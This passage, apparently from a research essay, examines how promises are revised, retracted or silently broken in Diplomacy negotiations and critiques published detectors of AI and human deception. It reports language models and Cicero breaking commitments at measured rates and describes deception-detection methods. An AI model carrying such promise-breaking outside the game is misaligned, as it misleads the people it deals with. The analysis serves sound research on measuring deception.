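# Tracking how promises are revised and retracted during a Diplomacy negotiation phase

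## The negotiation phase, its message record and the order of events

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Each player commands one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Before every set of moves, the players talk about what they intend to do, mostly in private and in pairs. Then each player secretly writes orders, and all the orders take effect at the same time.

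Much of the talk consists of promises. A promise here is a statement by which one power (the promisor) commits itself to another (the promisee) to give, or not to give, a certain order this phase. Researchers who study deception like the game because they can compare the promises in the messages with the orders actually given, which ought to show who broke their word.

Promises are hard to track because players keep talking after they make them. France may promise a move in the first minute of a phase, ask to change it in the fifth and drop it in the ninth. Anyone measuring betrayal must then choose which statement to compare with the orders, and for that they need to know who said what to whom, and in what order. Game records are good on who said what to whom but weaker on the order than one would expect, partly because of what the software stores and partly because messages that two players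 write to each other at the same moment have no order to record.

### The rules that bear on promises

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and negotiation tests for language models, reprints a short account of the rules, only part of which is needed to follow a promise. Play runs in spring and fall turns from 1901 on. Each turn opens with a negotiation phase, the period of talk before one set of orders is due, and then the units move. Armies occupy land, and fleets occupy sea and coast. Either kind moves one space at a time, though a chain of fleets can carry an army further, and a space holds only one unit. Thirty-four of the land spaces are supply centers, which let their owner keep units on the board and change hands only after a fall turn. A power with 18 of them wins.

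A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring space, or support another unit, including another player's. A supporting unit adds its strength to the other unit's attack or defense, but it can only do so in a space it could itself move to. When several units try to enter the same space, the one with the most support gets in. If the two with the most support are tied, the result is a standoff and neither enters.

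No rule enforces what players say to each other. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that private talks do not bind later moves, so success can depend on trust built over many turns. A promise therefore affects play only through what the promisee does in reliance on it. Because all orders are revealed at once, the promisee cannot react within the same turn to what it sees on the board. Its last chance to protect itself comes before the deadline, after which a power can no longer change its orders for the phase. The orders in force at the deadline are the final orders.

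Promises are best compared with orders, because the positions of the pieces after a turn can mislead. A player who promises to move a fleet into a space and orders the move has kept the promise, even if the fleet meets an equal force and the standoff leaves it where it was. A promised support can also be ordered and still fail, because an attack on the supporting unit normally cancels the support.

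### A constructed example: France, England and Germany

The following exchange is an invention and comes from no recorded game. Later sections reuse it.

It is Spring 1901, the opening turn, and the negotiation phase lasts ten minutes. France has a fleet in Brest and England has one in London, and either fleet can reach the English Channel in one move.

In minute 1 France promises England that the Brest fleet will go to the Mid-Atlantic and not to the Channel. England replies with a conditional promise that its London fleet will then go to the North Sea. In minute 6 France tells Germany that the Brest fleet is going to the Channel. At the deadline France's final order is Brest to the Channel, and England's is London to the North Sea. Both moves succeed.

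England has reason to mind, because a French fleet in the Channel borders London, a supply center that the English fleet has just left empty, and the next turn is a fall turn. Had England known, it could have prevented the move by ordering the London fleet to the Channel. France could not have supported its own fleet there, since it has no second fleet and its armies cannot enter the sea or support a move into it. England's other fleet, in Edinburgh, is also too far away to help. The two fleets would have reached a standoff, and the French fleet would have stayed in Brest. A warning was therefore useful to England only if it could still give that order.

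The story has four endings, which differ only in what France tells England after minute 6.

| Ending | What France tells England | What England can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A | In minute 7 France asks to change the deal, and England agrees | Refuse, or order London to the Channel; it has chosen to do neither |
| B | In minute 8 France announces that Brest is going to the Channel | Change its order, with about two minutes left |
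| C | France makes the same announcement five seconds before the deadline | Next to nothing, even if it sees the message |
| D | Nothing | Nothing, since it has no cause to |

Ending A is a renegotiation, in which the promisee accepts the change before the deadline. B and C are explicit retractions, in which the promisor tells the promisee before the deadline that the promise no longer stands, whether or not the promisee consents. D is a silent defection. B and C differ in notice, which is the time between England receiving the retraction and the last moment it can change its orders.

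All four cases have the same board and the same final orders, so comparing France's minute-1 message with its order shows a mismatch in every case. The cases differ only in their messages and the timing of those messages. The section on which statement binds covers how each case should be scored.

### Continuous chat and simultaneous rounds

Online games between people usually run as continuous chat. Players can write at any time, messages are delivered at once, and the other side may answer in seconds or not at all. Li and colleagues draw on two collections of conversations between human players, It Takes Two and WebDiplomacy. Online phases can last minutes or days, and their length greatly affects what counts as fair warning.

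In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between people and Cicero, a Diplomacy agent from Meta that combines a language model with a strategic planner. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. Each movement turn had a short limit of ten minutes, which the example above also uses.

In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, human and machine players sent 27,665 messages in total, and a typical game ran to fourteen movement turns. That comes to roughly eighty messages per turn, or about one every seven seconds. Nearly half of these messages went from one Cicero player to another, but a human player still received about ten messages per turn and wrote about eight, besides entering orders and marking every message, sent or received, for honesty. These are averages over whole games, and the early turns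 may well have been busier. Wongkamjan and colleagues suspect that the early turns overwhelmed inexperienced players and suggest fifteen minutes instead. A retraction that reaches the promisee's screen in minute 8 may therefore easily go unread until minute 9, or until after the deadline.

Most experiments with language models instead divide negotiation into rounds. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) describe a harness, a program that presents the game to a language model as text and turns the model's replies into messages and orders. Their benchmark has three rounds of negotiation per phase. In each round, all the models write at the same time, to one power, several or all, and the messages go out only after every model has written. Yao and colleagues also use three rounds, and their sample prompt includes the current round number and the messages from the previous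 round.

Sending messages in rounds changes which endings are possible. Suppose France makes its promise in round 1. In round 2, England accepts and offers to go to the North Sea, while France tells Germany about the Channel. France can then write to England only in round 3. If France announces the change in that round, England cannot reply, but it writes its orders afterwards and can still send the unit in London to the Channel. Endings B and C become the same, because every message of the last round goes out before anyone decides on orders, so France cannot send a warning five seconds before the deadline.

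Renegotiation is harder in a three-round game because a request takes one round and consent takes the next. France would have to ask in round 2, while England is accepting the original deal, and England could then agree in round 3. A request made in round 3 cannot be answered. If language models renegotiate less in three-round games than humans do in chat, the format may account for part of the difference.

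### What the record holds

All three projects use the same open-source Diplomacy engine. Wongkamjan and colleagues adapted it, Duffy and colleagues based their harness on it, and Yao and colleagues run their games on it. An analyst can therefore expect to find roughly the data the engine saves, plus anything the experimenters added.

According to the Diplomacy documentation's *diplomacy.engine.message* page, a message has a sender, a recipient (a single power or the whole game), a time in microseconds, the name of the game phase and a body. The server assigns the time when it stores the message, which may be later than when the player sent it. The designers chose this so that every time in the log would come from one machine's clock. A message has no field for when the recipient opened it. It also has no field for a round number, so a harness that works in rounds has to keep count separately.

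The sample prompt from Yao and colleagues places the model in round 2 but instructs it to fill the "phase" field of its reply with a fixed label that ends in 1. Someone who saved only the replies could not recover the round from that field.

The game record has less detail about orders than about messages. The Diplomacy documentation's *diplomacy.engine.game* page describes an order history arranged by phase and power, and the engine's source code (Paquette, 2019) declares its entries as plain strings with no time attached. Players can submit orders as often as they like while a phase is open, and by default a new order for a unit replaces the old one. The history keeps the final orders for the phase but not the earlier drafts. In the example, the standard history would show France's order from Brest to the Channel, but not whether France entered it in minute 5, just before writing to Germany,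 or before promising England the Mid-Atlantic.

Some experimenters have filled part of this gap. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked their human players to enter planned moves before the talk began and took the corresponding plans from Cicero's internal record, which gave them 3,960 statements of intent to compare with the messages and final orders. Such a record could show whether France meant to take the Channel from the start or changed its mind, but not what happened to its plans during the ten minutes in between. Duffy and colleagues have each model write a summary of the negotiations that states its intended moves, the moves it has agreed to, and whether it means to carry them out. Yao and colleagues collect a written negotiation strategy in each round. These are plans in the model's own words, and the model need not follow them, but they can be placed in the order of events, while the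 overwritten drafts cannot.

A phase can end before its deadline. Paquette sets a default of 300 seconds, which the organizer of a game can change, but the engine ends the phase early once every power under someone's control has submitted orders and switched off a flag that asks the others to wait. A ten-minute phase can therefore end in minute 8, so England in ending B gets two minutes of notice only if the phase runs its full length. The documentation describes a time for each archived game state, which marks when the phase closed. This time is a safer end point for measuring notice than the advertised deadline.

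Some log entries do not reflect a player's decision. If a model in Duffy and colleagues' harness takes more than 30 seconds, or returns malformed output or an invalid order, the harness retries and, if that fails, substitutes a hold for an order or silence for a message. In their benchmark, the rate of invalid orders from general-purpose models ranged from 6 to 14 percent. A unit that held when its owner had promised to move may therefore have done so only because the model failed to write a legal order. Similarly, silence that looks like ending D could be a retraction that the harness discarded because the model formatted it incorrectly. Telling these cases apart requires the harness's error log, because the game file does not distinguish them.

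Names cause two smaller problems. First, different powers are not always different players. In some of the games that Yao and colleagues set up, a single model commands several powers. Their sample prompt has one model playing both Russia and Turkey, and in the sample reply Turkey writes to Russia about coordinating against Austria. Any promise in such a message is one that the model makes to itself, so breaking it should hardly count as a betrayal. Second, abbreviations vary. Yao and colleagues write the Mid-Atlantic as MID in a sample order, while Wongkamjan and colleagues and the engine's documentation write MAO. A program that compared France's promise with its order letter by letter would report a broken promise when only the abbreviation differed.

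Copies of the log can differ, because the engine can filter messages by role so that a power sees only the messages it sent or received. England's copy of the example contains no message to Germany. Anyone looking for statements to third parties that clash with a promise needs the unfiltered history.

### When "later" has no answer

Often, one can sort the messages by time and treat the last one as the current state of the promise. In ending B, for example, a minute-8 message clearly replaces a minute-1 message. This method fails when messages cross.

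In a variant of ending B, France writes to England shortly after the start of minute 8 that the Brest fleet is going to the Channel after all. At nearly the same moment England, which has heard nothing since minute 1 and is still relying on the old promise, writes to France that all is fine and London is moving to the North Sea. The server stores France's message first and England's a second later. Sorted by time, the log shows a retraction followed by a friendly confirmation, so England appears to have consented and the explicit retraction looks like a renegotiation.

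The computer scientist Leslie Lamport dealt with the same problem in networks of machines. In a 1978 paper, *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, he set clocks aside and defined a relation that he called "happened before". Event *a* happened before event *b* in any of these cases:

- the same participant did both, and did *a* first;
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is the receipt of that same message;
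- a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

If no chain leads from *a* to *b* or from *b* to *a*, the two events are concurrent, meaning only that neither could have influenced the other through the messages under study. Concurrent events may be seconds or hours apart. Lamport's relation is a partial order because it leaves some pairs of events unordered.

This is close to what we want to know about promises, since the question is nearly always whether a power could have taken something into account. In the original exchange, a chain connects France writing the promise, England reading it, and England answering. England therefore offered the North Sea in view of the promise. In the variant, no chain connects France's retraction with England's confirmation, so the two are concurrent, and the one-second difference between their timestamps is not evidence of consent.

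France's message to Germany shows how Lamport's relation differs from clock order. France sent the message in minute 6, after its promise to England, so the promise happened before the message. England's actions in minutes 7, 8 and 9 are later by the clock, but unless France or Germany passes the news on, England doesn't know about the message and its actions do not come after it in Lamport's sense. If Germany forwarded the message to England in minute 7, a chain would link it to England's final order, which could then reflect what France told Germany even though France told England nothing about it.

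The order of events is simpler to establish with simultaneous rounds. All messages in a round are concurrent, because each model writes its own before seeing the others' from that round, and a message from round 1 happened before anything its recipient writes in round 2. The engine relies on every message in a game having a unique timestamp, so sorting by timestamp still puts the messages from one round in a sequence, but that sequence reflects only the order in which the server stored them. An analyst who has the round numbers should use them instead of the timestamps.

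Another problem with chat between people is that a message may arrive well before it is read. In Lamport's networks, a machine receives a message when it arrives, but a warning can help a person only once they have read it. The standard record contains no reading times, so an analyst can usually say only that England *could* have read the minute-8 message before the deadline. A reply that takes up the content ("then I am covering the Channel") proves that England had read the message by the time it replied. The honesty labels in the games of Wongkamjan and colleagues might also help, because a player who labels a message has presumably read it, and a time on the label would show by when. Without such evidence, the record looks the same whether England read the message too late or read it in time and ignored it.

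England may also enter its orders in minute 2, switch to another conversation and never return. France's retraction in minute 8 then gives two minutes of notice, which measures England's opportunity to change its order. But the retraction did not happen before the order in Lamport's sense, because that requires a chain of events through which England could have learned of the retraction before ordering. I expect the two measures to agree in slow games and differ in ten-minute ones.

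A language model sees only what is in its prompt, so a saved prompt shows exactly which words it had when it wrote. The prompt from which the model chose its orders needs to be checked to see whether it still included the retraction. Duffy and colleagues tell each model that it will not see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders and must pass on the important points to itself in its summary. If England's summary leaves out France's change of plan, England may write its orders without that information, even though it received the warning in round 3.

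## What published promise detectors do when a promise changes

Neither of the two main programs that count broken promises in Diplomacy checks whether a later message withdrew or replaced a promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues wrote the earlier one for their games with Cicero. Duffy and colleagues later took a different approach, using language models as judges. Both programs pick a statement out of the messages and compare it with the final orders, so they can count a change that both sides agreed to as a betrayal.

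### Looking up a promised move in the orders

Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to compare how often Cicero and human players deceive each other. Their 24 games contained 27,665 messages, so they needed a program to find promised moves in the messages and check whether the sender ordered them.

The program starts with a parser that turns English into abstract meaning representation (AMR), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph of events and their participants. To train the parser, annotators labeled 8,878 utterances from earlier games. They gave 4,412 of these an empty graph because remarks like "Lemme think about your idea" don't commit anyone to a move. Of the others, only 598 contained full information. Players leave out the unit or the place when both of them can see it on the map, and 562 utterances were agreements that didn't mention what the speaker was agreeing to. Training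 raised the parser's score on SMATCH, which measures how well its graphs match those of human annotators, from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100, so it still parses much of what players write incorrectly or incompletely.

From the graph, the program takes the move that the sender means to make. Accepting someone else's proposal counts as committing to it. The program then applies a formula, given here in simpler notation:

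$$\text{broken}(m, F) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when } m \in F \\ 1 & \text{when } m \notin F \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the move that one player promised another in a message, and $F$ is the set of final orders from the player who made the promise. A score of 1 marks what Wongkamjan and colleagues call a broken commitment.

The formula has no time index. It takes a move from one message and ignores all other messages, so it gives the same result whether the promise stood until the deadline or the players replaced it after five minutes. In the constructed example, it gives 1 for France's minute-1 promise in all four endings, including ending A, where England agreed to the change.

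The program scores France's later messages separately. In ending B, France announces that Brest is going to the Channel and then orders that move, so the message scores 0. The program now has one broken commitment and one kept commitment, and it doesn't link them, although they are two stages of the same promise. If France had written only "sorry, our deal is off", the program would have had nothing to score, because that message contains no move.

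When a promise is conditional, the formula can even flag the wrong player. Suppose that in ending B England reads the warning in time and orders its London fleet to the Channel instead of the North Sea. England has not broken its promise, which depended on France staying out of the Channel. But the formula still returns 1, because England's orders include no move to the North Sea.

AMR can express conditions, and the annotators had a role for them, but the formula has no term for a condition and the parser does not always capture one. Turkey once offered to cooperate if Italy would retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answered that it would do so if Serbia got dislodged. The parser read the answer as a promise to move *to* Serbia, and the program reported a broken commitment when Italy made no such move.

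Wongkamjan and colleagues also acknowledge that their detection looks back only to the previous message. Players often settle a plan over many messages. In a long conversation they print as an example of what the program misses, France and Germany discuss Norway, Belgium and Spain and agree to keep their border clear, while Germany plans to enter the Ruhr that same turn. The program therefore could not connect a retraction in minute 8 with a promise from minute 1, even if the formula could represent both. Outdated promises make the program count betrayals that never happened, while long negotiations make it miss some that did, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

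Wongkamjan and colleagues considered changed plans when they chose their definition of deception. In their example, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark instead to defend against France and doesn't tell England. Germany may not have meant to deceive England, but the researchers count this as deception because England still holds a false belief and may waste a support on it. That is a reasonable way to treat a silent defection. But their argument depends on England not knowing about the change, and their formula would give Germany the same score even if Germany had told England about Denmark straight away.

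### The rates and their errors

The program flagged few messages of any kind:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

(The four groups add up to 41 messages more than the stated total for the games, which is too few to matter.)

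To test these flags, Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the program's output with expert judgments on 4,792 messages. The program flagged 39 messages as lies, and the experts agreed on 20 of them. It missed 8 others that the experts considered lies. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, is 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of lies that it found, is 20/28, or 0.71. Both figures are rough because there are so few cases. The standard 95 percent intervals are about 0.36 to 0.66 for precision and 0.53 to 0.85 for recall.

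The experts were labelling lies, while the formula looks for broken promises. A player can make a promise sincerely and break it later, and some senders in these games had marked such promises as true. An expert who has read the whole conversation would presumably not call a promise a lie when both sides later agreed to change it, so any renegotiated promises in the sample should be among the 19 false alarms. They would then make up at most about half of all flags. The real share may be much smaller, because Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to parsing errors and to a definition tied to single moves. They do not count revised promises separately.

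Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero. The missing history weakens that conclusion somewhat, because people who discuss a plan and openly change it will be flagged when a less flexible player would not be. About 18 of the 35 flagged messages would have to be mistakes, of this kind or another, for the human-to-human rate to fall to the rate at which Cicero breaks commitments to humans. That share is close to the detector's general error rate, but Cicero's flags also contain errors, and if these are equally common the gap remains. Rereading the 35 conversations would settle the question with little work.

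*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later detector, CTRL-D, meant to warn a player before the orders are in. It uses Cicero's estimates of future reward to calculate how much the recipient of a proposal would gain by accepting if the proposer is honest, how much the recipient would lose if the proposer is not, and how much the proposer would gain if the recipient complies. A classifier combines these estimates with the wording of the message. On 1,000 messages from human games, of which the senders had marked 80 as lies, CTRL-D caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238.

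CTRL-D judges one proposal at a time, so it does not track changes to a promise either. This does little harm in the test on human games, because senders labelled their own messages, and a promise made in good faith keeps the label "true" whatever the players agree afterwards. It is a problem in a second test, which used unlabelled games. Reviewers saw the message history but decided each case by comparing the commitment in the proposal with the sender's final orders. They confirmed 73 percent of the flags, but some of the confirmed flags could be promises that the sender had since taken back.

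### Two judges and a confidence score

Duffy and colleagues dropped the parser and used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, in three steps:

1. One copy of the model, the first judge, reads the messages of a phase and marks those that contain a promise by the player under study.
2. If there are several candidates, the program keeps the promise to which the judge gave the highest confidence score.
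3. A second judge compares the promise with the orders for that phase and decides whether the player kept it.

The betrayal rate is the share of promises that the second judge labels broken. Judging by meaning instead of matching moves lets the second judge recognize indirect violations, such as supporting somebody else's attack on the promisee, and handle abbreviations correctly. The first judge also counts much vaguer language as a promise, including suggestions that begin with "Let's" or "We should".

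Duffy and colleagues print both prompts, which show where the history of a promise is lost. For each message, the first judge fills in six fields: whether there is a promise, its type, how specific it is, the judge's confidence, an explanation, and the words of the promise. None of these fields records a withdrawal, an earlier promise that the message replaces, or the time or round. A message such as "I can no longer go to the Mid-Atlantic" is not a promise to do anything, so the judge would naturally record no promise, and the message would be dropped at this step.

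The second judge receives a list of promises and a list of actions but not the rest of the conversation, so it has no access to any retraction the first judge left out. It reports whether the player kept the promise, the context of any betrayal (pressure, opportunism, long-term strategy or chaos), its confidence and an explanation. The prompt includes an instruction to consider whether the player was under severe pressure, but not whether the player had given any warning.

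The confidence rule favors the more firmly worded message regardless of order, so it can select either the old or the new version of a promise. Suppose France writes "I will move Brest to the Mid-Atlantic", later asks "would you mind if I took the Channel instead?", and moves there after England agrees. The first message is the plainer commitment and would probably score higher, so the program selects a promise that no longer stands and counts it as broken. If France instead opens with "let's keep the Channel quiet", later announces "I will move Brest to the Channel", and does so, the later message probably scores higher and France appears to have kept its word.

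Duffy and colleagues do not state whether the rule picks one promise per message, per recipient or per phase. If it picks one per phase, a promise to one power can displace a promise to another. France told Germany in minute 6 that Brest is going to the Channel, and that could become France's only recorded promise. France did what it told Germany, so even the silent defection in ending D would then count as a promise kept.

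### Betrayal rates by type of promise

Duffy and colleagues tracked four models in eight games each, always as France. Mean betrayal rates ran from 35.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. The rates differed far more between types of promise:

| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
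| Defense | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| Offense | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

A defense promise is a non-aggression pact, a neutrality promise is a commitment to stay out of a conflict, an offense promise concerns a joint attack, and a support promise offers help to another unit. The version Duffy and colleagues published at the AAAI-26 conference has the same method and figures but leaves out the prompts.

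Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's, but this difference explains little of the gap between their rates. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, its rate would still be about 48 percent. The two models break offense and support promises at similar rates and differ mainly on promises of defense and neutrality.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most restrict them because they understand the strategic disadvantage of keeping them. Difficulty with support orders would explain the pattern as well. A power can stay neutral while giving most of the orders available to it, but a promised support requires one particular order, correctly written. Duffy and colleagues report that models without special training rarely use support orders and often get them wrong when they do. The second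 judge's instructions treat a failure to provide promised support as a violation, so a mistaken order can look like a deliberate betrayal.

Joint attacks and supports are also the plans that two powers are most likely to adjust as they talk. If England decides in round 2 to attack somewhere else, the support that France offered in round 1 becomes useless, and France has good reason to drop it. A detector that misses the adjustment will report a broken support promise. Missed revisions should therefore raise the broken-promise rates for offense and support more than the rate for neutrality. Nobody has tested this, and it could hardly account for rates of 60 to 78 percent on its own, but the pattern may not reflect strategy alone.

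### Per message and per promise

The figures of 1.5 percent for humans and 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2 have different denominators, so they can't be used to compare how treacherous humans and language models are. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide by all messages, including greetings, questions and complaints about last turn, whereas Duffy and colleagues divide by promises. If one human message in ten contained a promise, 1.5 percent of messages would be 15 percent of promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how many messages contained a commitment that their program could check, so the actual rate per promise is unknown.

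The two programs would count different things even with a common denominator. One requires a specific move and misses agreements that develop over several messages, while the other accepts loose suggestions and reduces several promises to one. The games also differ, with people negotiating in ten-minute chats in one case and models negotiating in three simultaneous rounds in the other.

Results from another game show how much the denominator can matter. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a game modelled on *Risk*, with private negotiations of up to eight messages. They counted agreements and found that humans kept 65.4 percent of them, against 70.2 percent for a mixed group of models and 77.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Humans therefore broke about a third of their agreements, a rate of the same order as those in Duffy and colleagues'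 games and far above 1.5 percent. The rules of the two games are too different for a closer comparison. Counting agreements is also useful for studying revisions, because an offer that players negotiate and replace within one conversation never becomes an agreement and need not count as a broken one.

### A promise that cannot change

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by forbidding revision. It tested nine language models on six classic games from economics. In one of them, fishermen share a lake and each decides how many fish to catch, from none to five. If they catch too many between them, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The prompt includes the public announcements made by the model and the other players, and the model then chooses its actual catch in private. No messages pass between the announcement and the choice, so there is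 exactly one statement to compare with the catch.

On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Renegotiated promises cannot inflate these figures. However, the models did not make the announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned them so that every model would face the same choices. The models also had no way to tell anyone about a change of plan, so every departure was silent, and the 56.6 percent figure cannot be used to determine how many models would have given warning if they could.

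Many of the models that departed from their announcements might have had good reason to retract them openly. Shi and colleagues sort the departures by who benefits. Models departed 72.9 percent of the time when this would improve their own payoff without making the group worse off, compared with 38.4 percent when their gain would come at the group's expense. In a real negotiation, a proposal that helps one player without hurting the group has a fair chance of acceptance. Shi and colleagues also count a fisherman as a liar if he announces five fish but catches three to save the lake, though few partners would object. They had another model rate how far the reasoning behind each departure acknowledged the announcement. The middle level of their five-point scale is for neutral phrases such as "changing mind" or "reconsidering". Some of the cases at that level might have become open retractions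 if the models had been given a way to announce the change.

### A rule that does allow for revision

Work on a simpler bargaining game comes closer to what tracking promises in Diplomacy requires. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) have two language models share a pool of resources. The models take turns sending up to five messages each, then buy what they need at the same time. If together they ask for more of a resource than there is, neither earns anything. The paper's annotation category for abandoned agreements excludes any commitment that a model publicly revised, retracted or renegotiated before its final action. Under that rule, France would count as abandoning an agreement in ending D of the constructed example, but not in endings A and B. No published Diplomacy detector appears to apply such a rule.

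It would need adapting for Diplomacy first. With only two players, a model cannot tell a third party a different story. The messages also alternate, so a retraction and a confirmation cannot cross. Most importantly, both models choose their purchases after the messages end, so the partner can still react to a retraction in the last one. In a ten-minute chat, the same rule would also excuse France in ending C, even though the warning comes too late for England to use.

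## A promise ledger: the steps that create, change and end a promise

An analyst who wants to excuse openly changed promises has to know the state of each one at the deadline. A promise ledger is a running record of every promise in a phase, with its current state and the message that last changed it. Most of its parts already exist in research on programs that make commitments to each other and in software that tracks what a customer wants during a booking.

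### What an entry contains

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as $C(x, y, G, p)$. A debtor $x$ owes it to a creditor $y$ to bring about the condition $p$, and a group $G$ supplies the conventions and settles disputes. In Diplomacy the debtor is the promisor and the creditor is the promisee. The ledger leaves out $G$ because no group of players has the authority to enforce a promise. It also replaces the condition $p$ with an order, because a player can submit the promised order and the order can still fail.

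Tan (2019), in *Agent Madoff*, describes two kinds of deal that programs could make in a 2017 Diplomacy contest. An order commitment consists of a year, a season and an order. A demilitarized zone consists of a year, a season, a list of powers and a list of provinces that those powers agree to keep out of. The contest software always carried out agreed orders, and a power that had agreed to one move for a unit could not agree to another, so a deal never changed after acceptance. In ordinary play promises do change, and an entry needs more fields. France's minute-1 promise from the constructed example looks like this:

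| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Promisor | France |
| Promisee | England |
| Unit or province | Fleet in Brest |
| Promised or excluded order | Promised: move to the Mid-Atlantic |
| Condition | None |
| Phase | Spring 1901 |
| State | Standing |
| Created | Minute 1 |
| Last change | Minute 1, France's message to England |

France also promised to stay out of the Channel. This part gets its own entry, with the move to the Channel as an excluded order, because France can change one part of the promise and keep the other. If France later offers to have the Brest fleet support London's move into the Channel, the fleet can no longer go to the Mid-Atlantic, but it still stays out of the Channel, which is what England cares about.

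### The steps and who may take them

Singh lists six operations. The debtor can *create* a commitment, *discharge* it by bringing about the condition, or *cancel* it. The creditor or the group can *release* the debtor. *Delegate* and *assign* transfer the commitment to a new debtor or a new creditor, respectively, but have little use here because only France can order a French fleet. Singh considers commitments generally revocable and says the terms for revoking them are no less important than the terms for satisfying them. Diplomacy's rules contain no terms for revoking promises, so the ledger allows a promisor to withdraw at any time before the deadline. The scoring rule determines whether the withdrawal counts as an excuse.

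Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, designed a monitor that follows contracts, such as a car rental, while they run. They treat cancellation as an act, usually the debtor's, and violation as what happens when a deadline passes and the debtor has not done what it owed. Some earlier models counted a cancelled commitment as violated, which would give endings B and D the same result. Chesani and colleagues also include conditional commitments, which expire without a breach if the condition is not met in time. The ledger takes over both ideas. (Their *replace* operation means something else, though: it hands a commitment to a different debtor or creditor, while the ledger's exchanges one order for another.)

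| Step | Who takes it | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise outright | Promisor | No entry | Standing |
| Propose | Either power | No entry | Proposed |
| Accept | The power that received the proposal | Proposed | Standing |
| Decline | The power that received the proposal | Proposed | Lapsed |
| Restate | Promisor | Standing | Standing |
| Narrow | Promisor | Standing | Standing, with fewer permitted orders |
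| Replace | Both powers, by proposal and acceptance | Standing | Replaced; the new entry is standing |
| Release | Promisee | Standing | Released |
| Withdraw | Promisor, or the author of an open proposal | Standing or proposed | Withdrawn |
| Reinstate | Promisor | Withdrawn, released or replaced | Standing |
| Fulfil | Promisor, through its final orders | Standing | Fulfilled |
| Violate | Promisor, through its final orders | Standing | Violated |
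| Lapse | Nobody; the deadline passes | Proposed, or standing with a failed condition | Lapsed |

A proposal changes nothing until the other power accepts it. If France asks to alter the deal and England never answers, the old promise still stands.

Players sometimes put a promise on hold, as in "wait with that until I've heard from Germany". *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* has a pending state for such cases, which a promise enters through *suspend* and leaves through *reactivate*. In a ten-minute phase, withdrawing the promise and later reinstating it serves the same purpose.

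### How DAIDE handles cancellation

Diplomacy programs had a formal language for negotiating long before language models could play. The language, DAIDE, is named after the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, and its messages consist of three-letter tokens. France would propose its move as `PRP (XDO ((FRA FLT BRE) MTO MAO))`, where `PRP` marks a proposal and `XDO` marks an order that someone is to give.

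DAIDE does have a message that cancels a proposal. According to DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010), a power sends `CCL` followed by the earlier message. This works only until the other powers have agreed. A power can also use `CCL` to take back its own acceptance while a further party has yet to reply. After everyone has agreed, `CCL` has no effect, and a power that wants to get out has three options:

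- It can make a new agreement that conflicts with the old one, since the later agreement takes precedence.
- It can propose `NAR`, "no arrangement", which leaves the promisor free to give the order or not.
- It can send `FCT`, a statement of fact, which overrides an agreement without anyone's consent.

In the ledger, a conflicting agreement counts as a replacement, an accepted `NAR` as a release and `FCT` as a withdrawal. France's announcement in ending B would be `FCT (XDO ((FRA FLT BRE) MTO ECH))`.

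*Coding Press (2013)*, the programming notes for Albert, a Diplomacy bot, seems to contradict this with the remark that "There is no mechanism for cancelling". The remark concerns a player who answers yes to a proposal and then answers no. Albert's programmer planned to ignore the second answer. Between two powers the yes completes the agreement, so `CCL` would not have worked at that point either. But the notes also leave `CCL` and `FCT` out of the messages that Albert understands. To change a deal with Albert, another program had to propose something new, and Albert usually accepted a `NAR`.

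Albert also cancels an old arrangement when a new one conflicts with it and lasts at least as long. It treats a shorter conflicting arrangement as an exception, and the old one resumes afterwards. If France and England agree to keep the Channel empty permanently, and then agree that France may pass through this spring, the ban applies again in the fall. A ledger that covers one phase at a time can follow the same rule by copying long-term promises into each new phase and applying exceptions only to the phase they name.

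DAIDE lets the organizer of a game guarantee notice by stopping all talk a given number of seconds before the deadline for moves. With a limit of sixty seconds, the server would reject France's last-second warning in ending C, and any withdrawal it accepted would leave England at least a minute to change its orders.

### Updating the ledger

The procedure goes through the messages in order and then compares the surviving entries with the final orders:

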